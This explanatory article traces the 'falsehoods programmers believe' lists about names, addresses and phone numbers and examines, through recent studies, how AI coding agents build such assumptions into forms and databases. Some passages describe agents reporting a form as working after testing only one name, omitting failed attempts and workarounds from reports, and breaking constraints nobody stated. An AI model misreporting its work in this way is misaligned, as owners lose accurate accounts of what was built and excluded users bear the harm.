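# False assumptions about names, addresses, times and phone numbers in AI agents

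## Lists of false assumptions about names, addresses, times and phone numbers

Programmers keep lists of assumptions that software makes but that aren't always true, such as that everyone has a first and last name, that every address has a street, and that every day lasts 24 hours. The lists are called "falsehoods programmers believe", and the genre dates from 2010. These assumptions end up in programs because they hold nearly all the time, and the people they don't fit usually find out when a web form rejects what they enter. Language models now write a good deal of the world's software and handle a growing share of its records, which raises the questions of whether they make the same assumptions and who is harmed when they do.

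### From one surname to a genre

In *Your last name contains invalid characters*, the programmer John Graham-Cumming (2010) complained about a website that rejected the hyphen in his surname. The error message annoyed him more than the limitation did, because it put the fault in his name. He would have been satisfied with a message that the system could not process hyphens, which is what an airline clerk had told him. He wrote that he had been JOHN GRAHAMCUMMING on every flight he had ever taken.

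Patrick McKenzie replied the same day with a list of 40 false assumptions about names. He had programmed in Japan for several years and had broken many systems there "by the simple expedient of being introduced into them". The list begins with the assumption that people have exactly one canonical full name and ends with "People have names." It also includes the assumptions that names fit into a certain amount of space, that they never change, and that people write them in ASCII, the basic set of unaccented Latin letters, digits and punctuation. McKenzie had never seen a computer system that handled names properly and doubted that one existed. He ended by criticizing the most common design, a database table with one column for the first name and one for the last.

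The complaint was older than McKenzie's list. Willison (2007) had already linked to *Personal names around the world*, an article from the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards. The article describes designers whose forms and databases assume too much about foreign users. When McKenzie's list appeared, Willison (2010) pointed out that Django, a toolkit for building websites, split names into first and last in its user accounts. McKenzie's contribution was the format, a blunt, funny numbered list that was very easy to copy.

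Other programmers then wrote similar lists. Noah Sussman wrote one about time, which Boing Boing's *Falsehoods programmers believe* (2012) introduced as a riff on McKenzie's, and *More falsehoods programmers believe about time* added sixteen items on time zones alone. Michael Tandy's *Falsehoods programmers believe about addresses* was in circulation by 2016. Google's *Falsehoods Programmers Believe About Phone Numbers* has 26 items and is kept alongside libphonenumber, the company's free code library for reading and formatting phone numbers. Kevin Deldycke maintains a collection of these lists, and the log of additions in Track Awesome List's *Track Awesome Falsehood Updates Daily* runs to March 2025. Since July 2024 the collection has included falsehoods about falsehoods lists, and it also covers airline seat maps, fonts, families and bank account numbers.

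### What an item claims

Nearly every item claims that all things of some kind share a property, so one counterexample refutes it, however many cases fit. Tandy's list gives counterexamples under its claims. The first claim is that an address will at least include a building number, but the address "Royal Opera House, Covent Garden, London, WC2E 9DD" has none.

If an assumption about all names is false, it follows only that some names break it, so a programmer gains nothing by replacing it with the opposite rule. *Falsehoods programmers believe about null pointers*, by purplesyringa, cautions that the items on its list are misconceptions "because they don't apply globally, not because their inverse applies globally". McKenzie's list includes both "People's names are case sensitive" and "People's names are case insensitive", and both are false. Tony Rogers, who had worked on IBM's name-management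 software, explains why in Shine Solutions' *Falsehoods Programmers Believe About Names*, which gives an example for almost every item. Chinese and Japanese characters have no upper and lower case, so the distinction cannot apply to them, while people named Mackenzie or MacKenzie may care about it a good deal.

Rogers's examples refute some of the assumptions better than others. Against the claim that no million people share a name, he offers Zhang Wei, which reportedly belongs to over a quarter of a million people, short of the million he needs. He adds that about 20% of South Koreans have the surname Kim, but that is a different claim. His only counterexample to "People have names" is an isolated culture that he does not identify, and he concedes that this item is perhaps the hardest to illustrate. A reader of his post improved on it by changing the claim to one that matters in practice,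 that you *know* the person's name, which is false for any unconscious patient without papers. The item about people with awkward names being "weird outliers" expresses an attitude, so no counterexample can refute it.

A false assumption is a general rule about real-world data that has exceptions. A counterexample is a real, valid value that breaks the rule, so typing errors and invented values don't count.

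### Four places where an assumption takes effect

A programmer's assumption harms nobody until it gets into a program. *Awesome Falsehood*, Deldycke's collection, gives the example of a programmer who thinks a valid email address has exactly one @ sign and writes a check that refuses any address with two, although such addresses exist. Assumptions can affect how a program checks, stores and rewrites values, and how it compares records. A record with two fields, given name "John" and surname "Graham-Cumming", can illustrate all four.

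Storage comes first, because someone has to choose a table's columns before anyone can enter data. A table that requires a first name and a surname works for John Graham-Cumming but has no proper place for a person with only one name. If the surname column accepts only the letters A to Z, his surname loses its hyphen and becomes GRAHAMCUMMING. Phone numbers can lose characters too. Google tells programmers never to store them as numbers, because 007 and 7 are the same number but may be different phone numbers. Storage choices also affect other software. The UK's Department for Education would ideally have asked users of one service for their full name in a single box, but the service has to find each person in a database of qualified teachers that uses first name and last name.

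Validation is a check that accepts or refuses a value before the software stores or uses it. The website in Graham-Cumming's story refused his surname because it contained a character that the site's pattern didn't allow. Since the surname was correct, this was a false rejection, the refusal of a valid value. He could at least see at once that something had gone wrong, and he wrote a blog post about it.

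Normalisation means rewriting a value into a standard form, for example by changing case, removing accents or reordering parts. Graham-Cumming reported that Yahoo accepted the hyphen in the surname but changed the C of "Cumming" to lower case. A silent alteration occurs when software changes a valid value without notifying anyone. People notice it only if they happen to look, and often they cannot undo it. McKenzie's list of falsehoods includes the belief that an algorithm can transform names and then reverse the change without loss. For example, it is impossible to tell from the string GRAHAMCUMMING alone whether the original name had a hyphen, or where.

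Record matching is deciding whether two records describe the same person or thing. If a ticket has GRAHAMCUMMING and a passport has Graham-Cumming, software that matches only identical text will treat them as two people. One reader of Graham-Cumming's post described this mismatch between tickets and passports. Another waited an hour in a Japanese bank while clerks searched for an account, because the customer had written the surname in upper and lower case and the bank's system stored it in capitals.

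Failed matches are usually fixed with more normalisation. *The language of addresses* (2016), a post on a UK government data blog, describes a "matching engine" that recognises "72 Clover Lne" as 72 Clover Lane and finds the right entry. This is useful, but a program that strips hyphens, apostrophes and capitals to join two records for one person will also join people whose names differ only in what it stripped. Rogers gives the example of the Irish O'Hara and the Japanese Ohara. Google's advice for phone numbers helps with this problem. It recommends storing a number exactly as the user typed it unless somebody has verified the entry, so that a program can normalise a copy for searching and still keep the original.

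### Coding agents, operations agents and what they "hold"

An agent is a language model that uses tools such as a code editor, a database or a phone line to carry out a task over many steps. A coding agent writes, changes and tests software. It can put an assumption into any of the four places, and that assumption keeps affecting everyone who uses the program long after the agent has finished. An operations agent handles live records or requests, for example in customer service or data cleaning. Its assumptions directly affect the record it is working on. For example, it might take down the name "Graham-Cumming" from a caller and file him under C.

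The word "believe" in the titles of these lists was always loose. Few programmers would say that everyone has a surname, but many have built forms that require one. For agents, it is better to drop the word and say that an agent *holds* a false assumption if its work treats the assumption as having no exceptions. A coding agent that builds a sign-up form with a required surname field holds the assumption that everyone has a surname, even if the same model, in a chat window, would readily name Sukarno, the Indonesian president, as a man without one. The definition makes no claim about what happens inside the model.

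This standard is stricter than a quiz. A model may be able to recite all 40 of McKenzie's items, or have them open while it works, and the form may still reject Sukarno. Context Awesome's *awesome-falsehoods-programmers-believe* already offers one collection of the lists for AI agents to consult, but somebody still has to enter "Sukarno" to find out whether the form accepts it. Deldycke's *Awesome Falsehood* calls the lists "wordy unit-tests", after the small automatic checks that programmers run on pieces of code, and for agents that is the most useful way to read them.

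It can be unclear whether a false assumption is the agent's own or comes from the system it is working with. An agent that builds a form for the teachers' database has to ask for a first name and a last name, because the existing system needs both. If the agent points out that some people's names will not fit, it has taken the exceptions into account. Otherwise, an observer cannot tell whether it was respecting a constraint or had never considered the exceptions.

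### When a strict rule is worth having

The main objection to the lists is that strict rules catch mistakes. Most digits in a name field are probably typos. A rule against digits catches them, but it also rejects the name of Jennifer 8 Lee, Rogers's example of a person with a number for a middle name. Suppose 50 people type a digit by accident for every person whose name contains one. Dropping the rule would then let 50 wrong names into the database for each correct name it admitted, and wrong names also do harm, for example when a ticket doesn't match a passport.

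Handling every exception also takes time. A developer who commented on Graham-Cumming's post imagined that the best answer a product manager would give is to handle the most common 80% of cases properly, have a decent workaround for the rest, and come back to it later. Enthusiasts for these lists partly agree. *Falsehoods*, a collection, opens with misconceptions about the lists themselves, including the notion that every item applies to every situation.

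Whether an assumption is a fault therefore depends on what the form is for and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a mistyped name that gets through does harm E, and turning away a valid one does harm R. A rule that stops 50 mistyped names for every valid one it rejects is worthwhile when 50 × E is greater than R. For a newsletter it probably is, since a person whom the form turns away loses very little. For a bank account or a welfare claim, R could easily be several hundred times E, because somebody can correct a typing error later, while an applicant who cannot get past the form cannot open the account or make the claim. The applicant bears that harm, while the organisation saves on corrections. The organisation also sees no false rejections in its own data, because people who give up at the form never enter the database.

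Choosing the number of name fields involves a similar trade-off. *Ask users for Names*, a page of the British government's design guidance, recommends basing the choice on what users need. A single field accommodates the broadest range of names, but software cannot then reliably pick out the parts. Multiple fields provide the parts but increase the risk that someone's name will not fit.

Much of the conflict goes away once the software can prompt the user to confirm an entry, rather than only accept or refuse it. Statisticians call this kind of check a "soft edit". The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) uses the term for checks that pick out suspicious values for further investigation, and "hard edits" for checks that identify errors, such as a code missing from the official classification. A soft edit on the name form would show the message "Your name contains a digit. Is that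 right?" Most of the 50 would correct their slip, and Jennifer 8 Lee would click yes. R falls to one extra click, and the rule still catches most of what it caught before. Similarly, U.S. Web Design System's *Name*, the American government's guidance for its own websites, recommends that designers consider confirming very short or empty name fields, and tells them not to require an entry in every field.

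People click through warnings, especially on a form that produces a lot of them. A warning also needs somebody available who knows the answer, such as the person filling in a form or a caller on the line with an operations agent. An agent that cleans 10,000 old records overnight has nobody to ask, so it has to leave the doubtful values alone or queue them for staff to review.

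## How unstated assumptions enter an agent's work

A coding agent can usually ask the person who made the request, unlike an agent that cleans records overnight. But the request seldom mentions people who have only one name or whose address has no number, and the finished program will still either accept or reject their details.

### From request to rule

Suppose the owner of an online shop types only "add a sign-up form". This request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out a fact its correct solution depends on. The owner has not said where the customers live, whether the shop needs their legal names, or which other programs will read the data. In an ordinary software project, people would have several chances to raise these questions before the form went live. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) argues that generating code straight from a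 prompt removes those chances, and calls the resulting risk "assumption injection".

The agent cannot leave these questions open, because a database column must have a type and a setting for whether it may be empty. If the request doesn't specify these, the model chooses a default. Suppose it makes the surname a required column. The agent then writes a form to match the column and a test that signs up Jane Smith. The test passes, and the agent reports that the form works, although it has only tested a name with a surname. A month later, another agent adds invoices, finds the required surname in the code and relies on it. By then, nobody reading the code can tell whether the owner asked for the rule.

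*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) defines an implicit assumption as a proposition that the prompt does not state but that the code treats as true. There must also be an alternative that would satisfy the prompt equally well but make the code behave differently on some input. The required surname qualifies, since a form with an optional surname would also have met the request for a sign-up form. Wu examined 180 programs that models had written for ambiguous tasks and found between two and five such assumptions in each, with an average of 3.8. In 86% of the tasks, at least one assumption concerned input validation, such as the format or range of a value.

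Many of the assumptions in Wu's study are ordinary programming choices, such as whether a search returns two numbers or their positions in a list, and are not false. Only 4% of the tasks involved an assumption about how to store data, so the average number of assumptions is a poor guide to how many a whole sign-up form would contain.

Leaving a single word out of a request can lead a model to make a wrong assumption. In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) asked a model for a function that computes the volume of a triangular prism, and it wrote a correct one. When they removed the word "triangular", the model wrote a function that expected the user to supply the area of the base. This code ran but didn't do what the original request required.

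### Habits from existing code

Some of a model's defaults come from the code in its training data, much of which has the first-name and last-name columns that McKenzie complained about. The review *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026) cites studies that link defects in the code that models are trained on to faults in the code they generate, and experiments in which filtering or rewriting the training data changed the quality of the models' output.

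Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, tested whether models repeat old mistakes. They took real bugs from open-source Java projects, each with the programmers' eventual correction, and kept the 546 whose corrections changed existing lines. For each bug, they gave a model the code above the faulty line, asked it to continue, and compared its first new line with the buggy and corrected versions. The seven models were GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama-13B, Gemma-7B, StarCoder2-15B and CodeGen-350M. All are old by now, since the newest dates from 2024.

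A little under half of the completions resembled neither the correct line nor the buggy one. The rest were split about evenly, with an average of 151 correct and 149 buggy completions per model. The models did much better on ordinary lines from the same projects. GPT-4, for instance, exactly reproduced the correct line 30% of the time on ordinary code and 12% of the time where there had been a bug.

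The even split is weaker evidence than it looks, because a buggy line and its correction often differ by only a word or a symbol. A model that had never seen either might produce lines similar to each about equally often. The researchers also judged the lines by their text, since they could not run a single line by itself. Exact copies are stronger evidence. Guo and colleagues report that 44.44% of the bugs were identical to the historical ones, although their counts for the seven models add up to 415 of 1,043, or about 40%. For GPT-4o, the share was 83%.

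A repeat of the test used bugs from October 2021 to September 2023, which were less likely to be in the training data. GPT-4o still split almost evenly, with 28.5% correct and 29.9% buggy completions, but only about a fifth of its buggy lines were exact copies. Probably, memorization explains many of the copies and something more general explains the even split. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better on the original bugs, with 192 correct and 178 buggy completions.

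*Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) searched a public training corpus for 16,899 one-statement bugs and their fixes. For 67% of the pairs, the corpus contained neither version. When it contained only one, that was the fix about twice as often as the bug. Even so, the five small open models tested wrote the buggy line far more often than the fixed one, including when the corpus contained neither. Having the bug in the training data made this worse, while having the fix there barely helped. The paper suggests that a bug is often a natural thing to write at that point, which is why a programmer wrote it in the first place.

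These proportions may not hold for the agents of late 2026. Newer versions within a model family typically produce fewer bugs, according to *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025). Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment on the current leading models. It is safer to infer that agents still tend to write what programmers usually write, because that tendency follows from how language models learn.

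False assumptions about people could be more persistent than Java bugs. Somebody had noticed and corrected every bug in these experiments, but a surname column that shuts out people with one name often never gets corrected, because the program runs, its tests pass, and the people it rejects don't work on the project. Existing code would then contain the faulty version far more often than the better one. Nobody has tested this inference, and models also learn from blog posts and discussions, including the falsehoods lists, which might weaken the effect.

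### Defaults about country and culture

A missing country affects more of a sign-up form than almost any other missing fact, since the right format for an address or phone number depends on it. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, studied what chatbots do when a question about public rules does not name a country. They wrote 60 short prompts, each in English and Mandarin Chinese, on subjects such as taxes, pensions and unemployment insurance, and removed every clue to the country. They gave these to seven models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-Chat. They used three system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question) and collected 2,520 answers. One bilingual annotator labelled all the answers by hand, and a second relabelled 150 of them and agreed on 83%.

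The table shows how often the models assumed the country that goes with the language, averaged over all seven.

| System prompt | English question, US rules | Chinese question, China's rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 51% |
| "You are a helpful assistant", with a request to be direct and concise | 25% | 45% |
| Give a single best answer | 74.5% | 53.3% |

When the models didn't have to give a single answer, most of their responses to English questions compared several countries or stayed general. When they did have to, three in four responses used American rules. About half the responses to Chinese questions were about China in either case. The language of the question mattered more than the developer's country. When Chinese-developed models had to give a single answer to an English question, they used American rules more often (81%) than American-developed models did (70%).

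Code often forces a choice, as the third system prompt did. A chatbot can reply that unemployment insurance varies from country to country, but a postcode field has to either accept letters or reject them. The answers to that prompt are therefore probably the better guide to a coding agent's defaults, although Wang and Suresh didn't test agents or forms. Their prompts also gave less context than most real requests. An agent working on an existing online shop may find prices in rupees or help pages in Portuguese, from which a capable agent could work out the country. The risk is greater in new projects with instructions in English, because programmers all over the world use English even when their customers don't.

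Models can also default to American or British culture when a prompt names no country. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave small open models creative-writing prompts that mentioned no country. They compared the models' internal activity during the responses with typical patterns for 22 countries and regions. The closest match was the United States for 33.1% of responses and the United Kingdom for 26.9%. The study tested creative writing rather than database work, but these models also had only the English prompt to go on.

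Naming a place strongly affects which units a model assumes. Bui, Park and colleagues (2025), in *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, asked seven open models for economic figures, food prices and distances without saying which units to use. The models always gave food prices per kilogram for countries that use kilograms and per pound for the United States. They always gave distances between German, Russian, Chinese or Japanese cities in kilometres, and they gave distances between American cities in miles 73% of the time. But when asked for a country's GDP per person, they answered in US dollars 80% of the time and in the local currency 17% of the time. Dollars are the usual unit for such figures, so this convention is reasonable for a table of national incomes but would be a bad one for a shop in Kenya.

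The models were also less accurate in units other than their defaults. On a scale where 100 is perfect, Llama 3.3 70B scored 57 on food prices per kilogram and 29 when Bui and colleagues asked for the same prices per pound. Making the largest models reason step by step removed most of these gaps, but the longer answers cost more, up to 300% more for a GDP figure in Eritrean nakfa. An agent may therefore make more mistakes in an unfamiliar unit even when it has been told which unit to use.

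### Reciting exceptions and applying them

No published study appears to have compared models' answers about names, addresses or phone numbers with the code they write to handle them, so it is unknown how often a model that can recite the falsehoods lists still builds a form that relies on those falsehoods. The closest evidence comes from other subjects.

In an early study, *Exploring the Evidence-Based Beliefs of LLM-Based Programming Assistants*, Brown and Cusati (2024) asked five assistants about 17 research findings on software engineering. About 65% of the answers agreed with the findings, but the study did not check whether the assistants' code followed the findings. Demonstration videos of Devin, an early coding agent, had prompted the study. In them, Devin debugged programs by printing out values, a method that research discourages, although it had better tools available.

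*SoK* (2026), a review of secure code generation, scored models on their knowledge of secure coding and on how often their code was both working and secure. The models usually knew the relevant ideas but scored substantially lower when they had to write the code, as did a model with extra security training. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because a program that doesn't work counts as a failure to apply security knowledge even if security had nothing to do with it.

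The gap also appears within a single response, where a model can mention a check in its reasoning and then leave it out of the code. *Decalage* (2026) compared the reasoning that small models wrote before their code with the code itself. When the reasoning mentioned a check, the code contained one in 33.5% of functions, or 49.9% when the prompt included a request for secure code. When the reasoning did not mention a check, the figures were 12.9% and 16.7%. The study detected checks by searching for certain text patterns, so it may have missed some written in an unusual way.

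Al-Kaswan and colleagues found something similar in their bug experiment. They calculated the probability that a model gave to each word or symbol in the buggy and fixed lines, and compared the lowest probability in each line. The fixed line scored higher in 68 to 79% of pairs, yet the models wrote the bug more often. Other measures favoured the bug when it was the only version in the training data, so the results are not enough to conclude that the models had learned which version was correct.

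Current models do much better with requirements that someone has discussed with them. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models as freelance programmers on 100 tasks adapted from real jobs on the hiring site Upwork. Each agent first questioned a simulated client. It then built the software in one run and answered questions about the client's requirements in another, so that the questions could not give it hints. When an agent explained a requirement correctly, its software passed that requirement's tests 86 to 91% of the time, depending on the model.

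These models, then, are probably worse at raising an exception unprompted than at handling one they are told about. A client who says "some of our customers have only one name" is likely to get a form that works for those customers. Small models also benefit from explicit rules. Kaye (2026), in *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, found that five of them adapted numbers, dates and times to another country's conventions more accurately when the prompt included the rules. But the user has to think of people with one name before mentioning them, and that is most of the problem.

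### Asking the user

The obvious remedy is to ask the client. Li and colleagues measured how much this helps by running two of the nine models they tested under three conditions. GPT-5.6 Luna passed all the tests on 6% of tasks when it could not ask questions, 49% when it could, and 75% when it received the complete requirements at the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%. The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, reached 67% when it could ask questions.

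The jump from 6% to 49% overstates how much asking questions would help with a typical sign-up form. The hidden tests depended on details that nobody could guess, such as the exact way to start the program and the format of its output, and the instructions told the agents to ask about these. *ClarEval* (2026), which removes the goal or a necessary condition from short coding problems, also tells the agent to ask when something is missing. Such tests measure how well agents ask when told to. Without such instructions, models have often just started coding. In HumanEvalComm, an earlier benchmark cited by Wu, they usually wrote code even though the description was ambiguous or incomplete.

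One reason agents make unstated assumptions may be that they don't recognise when a task description is unclear. Larbi and colleagues asked models to sort clear task descriptions from unclear ones. Their scores ranged from −0.1 to 0.55, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. When the same models wrote code from the unclear descriptions, the share of correct programs fell by 20 to 40 percentage points. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and the tasks were short exercises.

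Newer agents still overlook some kinds of missing information more than others. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) measured how much of the necessary information three coding agents established before writing any code. All three did best on the task's purpose and scope. OpenAI's Codex covered only 41.9% of data semantics, the category closest to rules about what a name or an address may contain.

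The most worrying result for sign-up forms comes from *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The study took 48 computer tasks and removed or blurred the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the constraints (such as which data the agent must not touch). It tested every combination of five models and four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's tools and memory, in 20,160 runs. When the goal was missing or unclear, task completion was 57 percentage points lower than with full instructions. When the constraints were missing or unclear, completion was only 2 points lower, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 points.

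Huang and colleagues estimated what would have happened if each agent that asked a question had then performed as well as it did with full instructions. Many unfinished tasks would have succeeded, but most of the broken constraints would have remained. This is probably because agents ask when they are stuck, and a missing constraint does not stop them from working. Similarly, an agent that lacks a fact about customers' names can still build a good-looking form. The comparison is imperfect, because the constraints in the study concerned permissions and access rather than the contents of data.

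How often agents asked questions varied more between harnesses (the software around the model) than between models. A company could therefore make its agents ask more by changing the harness, without waiting for a better model.

### When a question is worth asking

Each question an agent asks interrupts somebody. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with missing information, concludes that agents lack a reliable way to ask only when the answer is worth the interruption. A question is worth asking when p × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that the agent's default assumption is wrong, L is the loss if it is wrong, and c is the loss caused by asking.

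If one person in 500 has a single name, a shop that requires a surname and expects 5,000 customers would turn away about ten of them, so asking the owner about the rule is worth the half a minute it takes. A chess club with 40 members probably has nobody with a single name, and its secretary knows them all anyway. But neither the owner nor the secretary would tolerate a separate question about every column in the table. People who have to answer twenty questions before any work begins will stop reading them or tell the agent to use its judgement, and the agent will then go back to its defaults.

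One broad question can replace many narrow ones. "Which countries will your customers live in?" bears on addresses, phone numbers, dates and currency, and any shop owner can answer it. A question only helps if the person knows the answer. An owner who has never met anyone with a single name may say that everybody has a surname, and the agent will then build a form that wrongly requires one, with the owner's approval. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses 700 underspecified programming tasks to study both whether users can answer a question and how valuable each kind of missing information is.

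An agent that asks only when the owner stands to lose will also ask too rarely, because most of the harm falls on the people the form rejects. But Wang and Suresh point out that frequent questions from chatbots are hardest on newcomers and foreign students, who may not know the official terms needed to answer them.

Instead of asking a question, an agent can state its assumptions and let the user object. The work doesn't have to wait for an answer, and users learn about issues they would never have thought of. Wu built a tool that lists the assumptions in a piece of generated code and rewrites only the affected parts when the user changes one. Finding the assumptions is still difficult. The best open-source setup scored 0.66 at naming the same decisions as a reference list, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and spurious items.

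Agents' ordinary reports leave out a great deal. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much readers could learn about the state of 37 coding tasks. Readers with the full record of the agent's work could answer 92.7% of the questions, while those with only its reports to the user could answer 52.0%. The agents themselves answered 93.6% when asked directly. The questions covered things like failed attempts and workarounds rather than assumptions about data, but the shop owner is in a similar position. The owner might well get a useful answer to "What did you assume about my customers?", but only by thinking to ask it before the form goes live.

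## Names, addresses and phone numbers in code that agents write

A sign-up form typically asks for a name, an address, a phone number and an email address. The code programmers usually write to check and store these works for most people but fails for some. An agent that writes the same code will fail the same people unless somebody gives it a better design.

### A letters-only rule for names

Programs often check a value against a regular expression, a pattern that describes which strings of characters to accept. The classic one for names is `^[A-Za-z]+$`. The `^` and `$` mark the start and end of the value, the square brackets allow any of the 52 unaccented Latin letters, and the plus sign requires at least one of them. Programmers wrote rules like this long before agents did. Suppose a form has a first-name field and a last-name field, requires both, and applies the pattern to each.

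This pattern accepts "Jane Smith". The table shows the results for five other values under this pattern and a wider one, `^[\p{L}\p{M}' -]+$`, which allows letters and accent marks from any script, straight apostrophes, spaces and hyphens.

| Value | Letters-only pattern | Wider pattern |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien | Fails on the apostrophe | Passes, unless the user's phone typed a curly apostrophe |
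| José | Fails on the é | Passes |
| Santos Silva, a two-word surname | Fails on the space | Passes |
| 田中太郎, a full name | Fails on every character | Passes in one field and leaves the other empty |
| Sukarno, with no surname | The empty last-name field fails | The empty last-name field fails |

The first three names fail because of their characters, so a pattern that allows more characters would mostly fix the problem. The last two don't match the form's two fields. 田中太郎 (Tanaka Tarō) has the family name first and no space. Its owner can divide it, but has to work out that "first name" means the part that comes last. Sukarno is a single name, so it can't be divided. The W3C warns that people with only a given name will type "." or "Mr." as a surname to get past the form. The letters-only pattern would refuse both because of the full stop, but it would accept "Mr", so the form would store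 a false surname after refusing the true answer.

The wider pattern still rejects Jennifer 8 Lee, and every further extension is another guess about which characters names contain. For most purposes it is better to use no pattern and reject only empty values. Some programmers ban apostrophes for security, because an apostrophe ends a piece of text in the database language SQL, and an attacker can use one to insert a command. A parameterised query removes that danger by sending the value to the database separately from the command, so the program can safely accept names like O'Brien.

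Deleting the forbidden characters is worse than refusing them, since nobody sees an error. O'Brien becomes OBrien, and 田中太郎 becomes an empty string. José becomes either "Jos" or "Jose", depending on how the computer encoded the é. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, allows é to be written as one character or as a plain e followed by a separate accent. The two look the same on screen but differ as data, so a customer who signs up on one device may not be able to find their account from another.

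Unicode's normal forms deal with this by converting both versions to one, but they can also change a name. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and colleagues, 2026), a test of coding agents on problems from non-English software, gives the example of the kanji 神, which has two codes. Careless normalisation merges the rarer code into the common one. As with phone numbers, the answer is to keep the original and normalise only a copy.

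Changing letter case also causes errors. Python's `title()` function, which capitalises each word, turns McNamara into Mcnamara and van der Waals into Van Der Waals. The W3C uses these two names to argue that forms should preserve the user's capitals. Converting to lower case can also fail. In Turkish, the lower-case form of I is ı, without a dot, but Python's standard function produces i. If someone registers once as Işık and once as IŞIK, a program that compares the lower-case versions will treat them as two users. Applying the Turkish rule to everyone would turn the English name Ian into ıan, so the program needs to know which language each name is in.

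Minimum and maximum lengths can both cause errors with real names. A minimum of two letters excludes people whose whole name is one letter. Where developers want to discourage initials, the W3C suggests a warning. One of the W3C's example names, José Eduardo Santos Tavares Melo Silva, has 38 characters, and a column that silently cuts values at 30 would store it as "José Eduardo Santos Tavares Me". Some systems count bytes rather than characters, and the four-character name 田中太郎 takes up 12 bytes in UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web.

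### One name field instead of two

The W3C asks designers to consider first whether they need separate fields at all. If they don't, one field for the full name accepts everyone in the table. Most programs that split names do so for a particular purpose, such as greeting a customer or sorting a list, and an extra optional field can serve each purpose directly. A table on this plan might have these columns:

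```
person_id    a number that the system assigns and never changes
full_name    text, required, stored as typed
greeting     text, optional ("What should we call you?")
sort_name    text, optional
```

The greeting field also helps when a program would split a name correctly but still address the person wrongly. Björk Guðmundsdóttir would not expect to be called Ms. Guðmundsdóttir, because the second part of her name just means "Guðmundur's daughter". Many Thais go by a nickname unrelated to their official name. The sort field is useful in Japan, where lists follow pronunciation, which readers can't always tell from the characters. For example, the surname 東海林 may be either Tōkairin or Shōji.

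The separate `person_id` protects people who change their names. If other tables refer to customers by name, or a program builds usernames from surnames, a name change through marriage or a court order can break the link between a customer and their purchases. With a fixed number as the key, changing a name is an ordinary edit. A service that has to find older records can add a field for earlier names. The W3C suggests labelling it "Previous name" rather than "Maiden name", since men change their names too.

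Dürst recalled on a W3C mailing list that the W3C's specialists once told other groups to replace "first name" and "last name" with "given name" and "family name". This was "actually not good enough", and later advice favoured free-form fields. The newer design has small problems too. A blog post, *forming names* (2025), describes a nomination form with one field for the nominator's full legal name and another for a greeting name. Some people typed the same name in both, and the form accepted it. They may have misunderstood the second question, or they may simply like their full name.

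A single name field works poorly when another system needs the parts of a name separately, as the database of British teachers does. Code can only guess how to split "José Eduardo Santos Tavares Melo Silva", so the form has to ask for the parts. It can still label the fields "given name" and "family name" and leave the second optional, with a documented rule for what to send the other system when it is empty. If the name has to match a passport or driving licence, the form should say so, as *Names and addresses*, guidance from Hennepin County, Minnesota, recommends. The guidance also recommends turning off the browser's spellchecker for names.

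### Addresses without a state, a number or a postcode

An American programmer's address table often requires a street, a city, a two-letter state and a five-digit ZIP code, and each of these requirements excludes somebody. Hong Kong has no postcodes, so a customer there has to invent one. Singapore has no states. A British customer might put a county in the state field, but according to the Royal Mail, a county isn't part of a correct UK address, and *Ask users for Addresses*, from the British government's design guidance, recommends making the county optional. A separate, required house-number field would exclude the Royal Opera House, which has no house number. The centre of Mannheim in Germany has addresses such as "C3 17", in which C3 is a block rather than a street.

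Sometimes an address has a postcode but the user doesn't know it. The DWP Design System, from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, describes an address search in which both the postcode and the building number are optional. A user may be looking for a business or a care home without knowing its postcode, and someone new to the country may not know what a postcode is.

Postcodes belong in text columns. An integer column drops leading zeros, so Boston's ZIP code 02108 becomes 2108, and the error is easy to miss. If every address is American, a program can fix this by padding the number back to five digits. But 2108 is also the postcode of Palm Beach, near Sydney, so a shop with Australian customers has to check the country first. An integer column can't hold the British postcode SW1A 1AA at all, but that does less harm because someone notices the error.

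A program can store postcodes as text and still tidy them. The British guidance tells designers to accept postcodes in upper or lower case, with or without spaces, and even with stray hyphens or brackets, and to ignore the unwanted characters. Postcodes have an official form, so a program can turn "sw1a1aa" into "SW1A 1AA" without losing information, but similar changes to a name can lose information.

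*Ask users for Addresses* recommends separate address fields only for a known set of countries whose addresses all fit one format. When designers expect many formats and don't need the separate parts, it recommends one large text box. People can paste an address into the box, but the program can't easily point out a missing postcode or use the postcode to work out a delivery charge. For British addresses, the guidance also describes a lookup tool that fills in the rest of the address from a postcode. The tool needs a manual alternative because some addresses are abroad or missing from its list.

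A shop that sells worldwide can ask for the country first, then show the address fields that country uses and require a postcode only where one exists. Many teams used to skip this because it took extra work. That is now a weaker reason because an agent can write the code quickly, although somebody still has to keep the table of each country's fields up to date.

Country lists also contain assumptions. Google's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* for libphonenumber, its phone number library, explains that the library could not support Kosovo as a region until Kosovo received a region code. Jersey has its own code, JE, but some forms list its residents under Great Britain. A form with a required country menu should therefore include an "other" option with room to explain.

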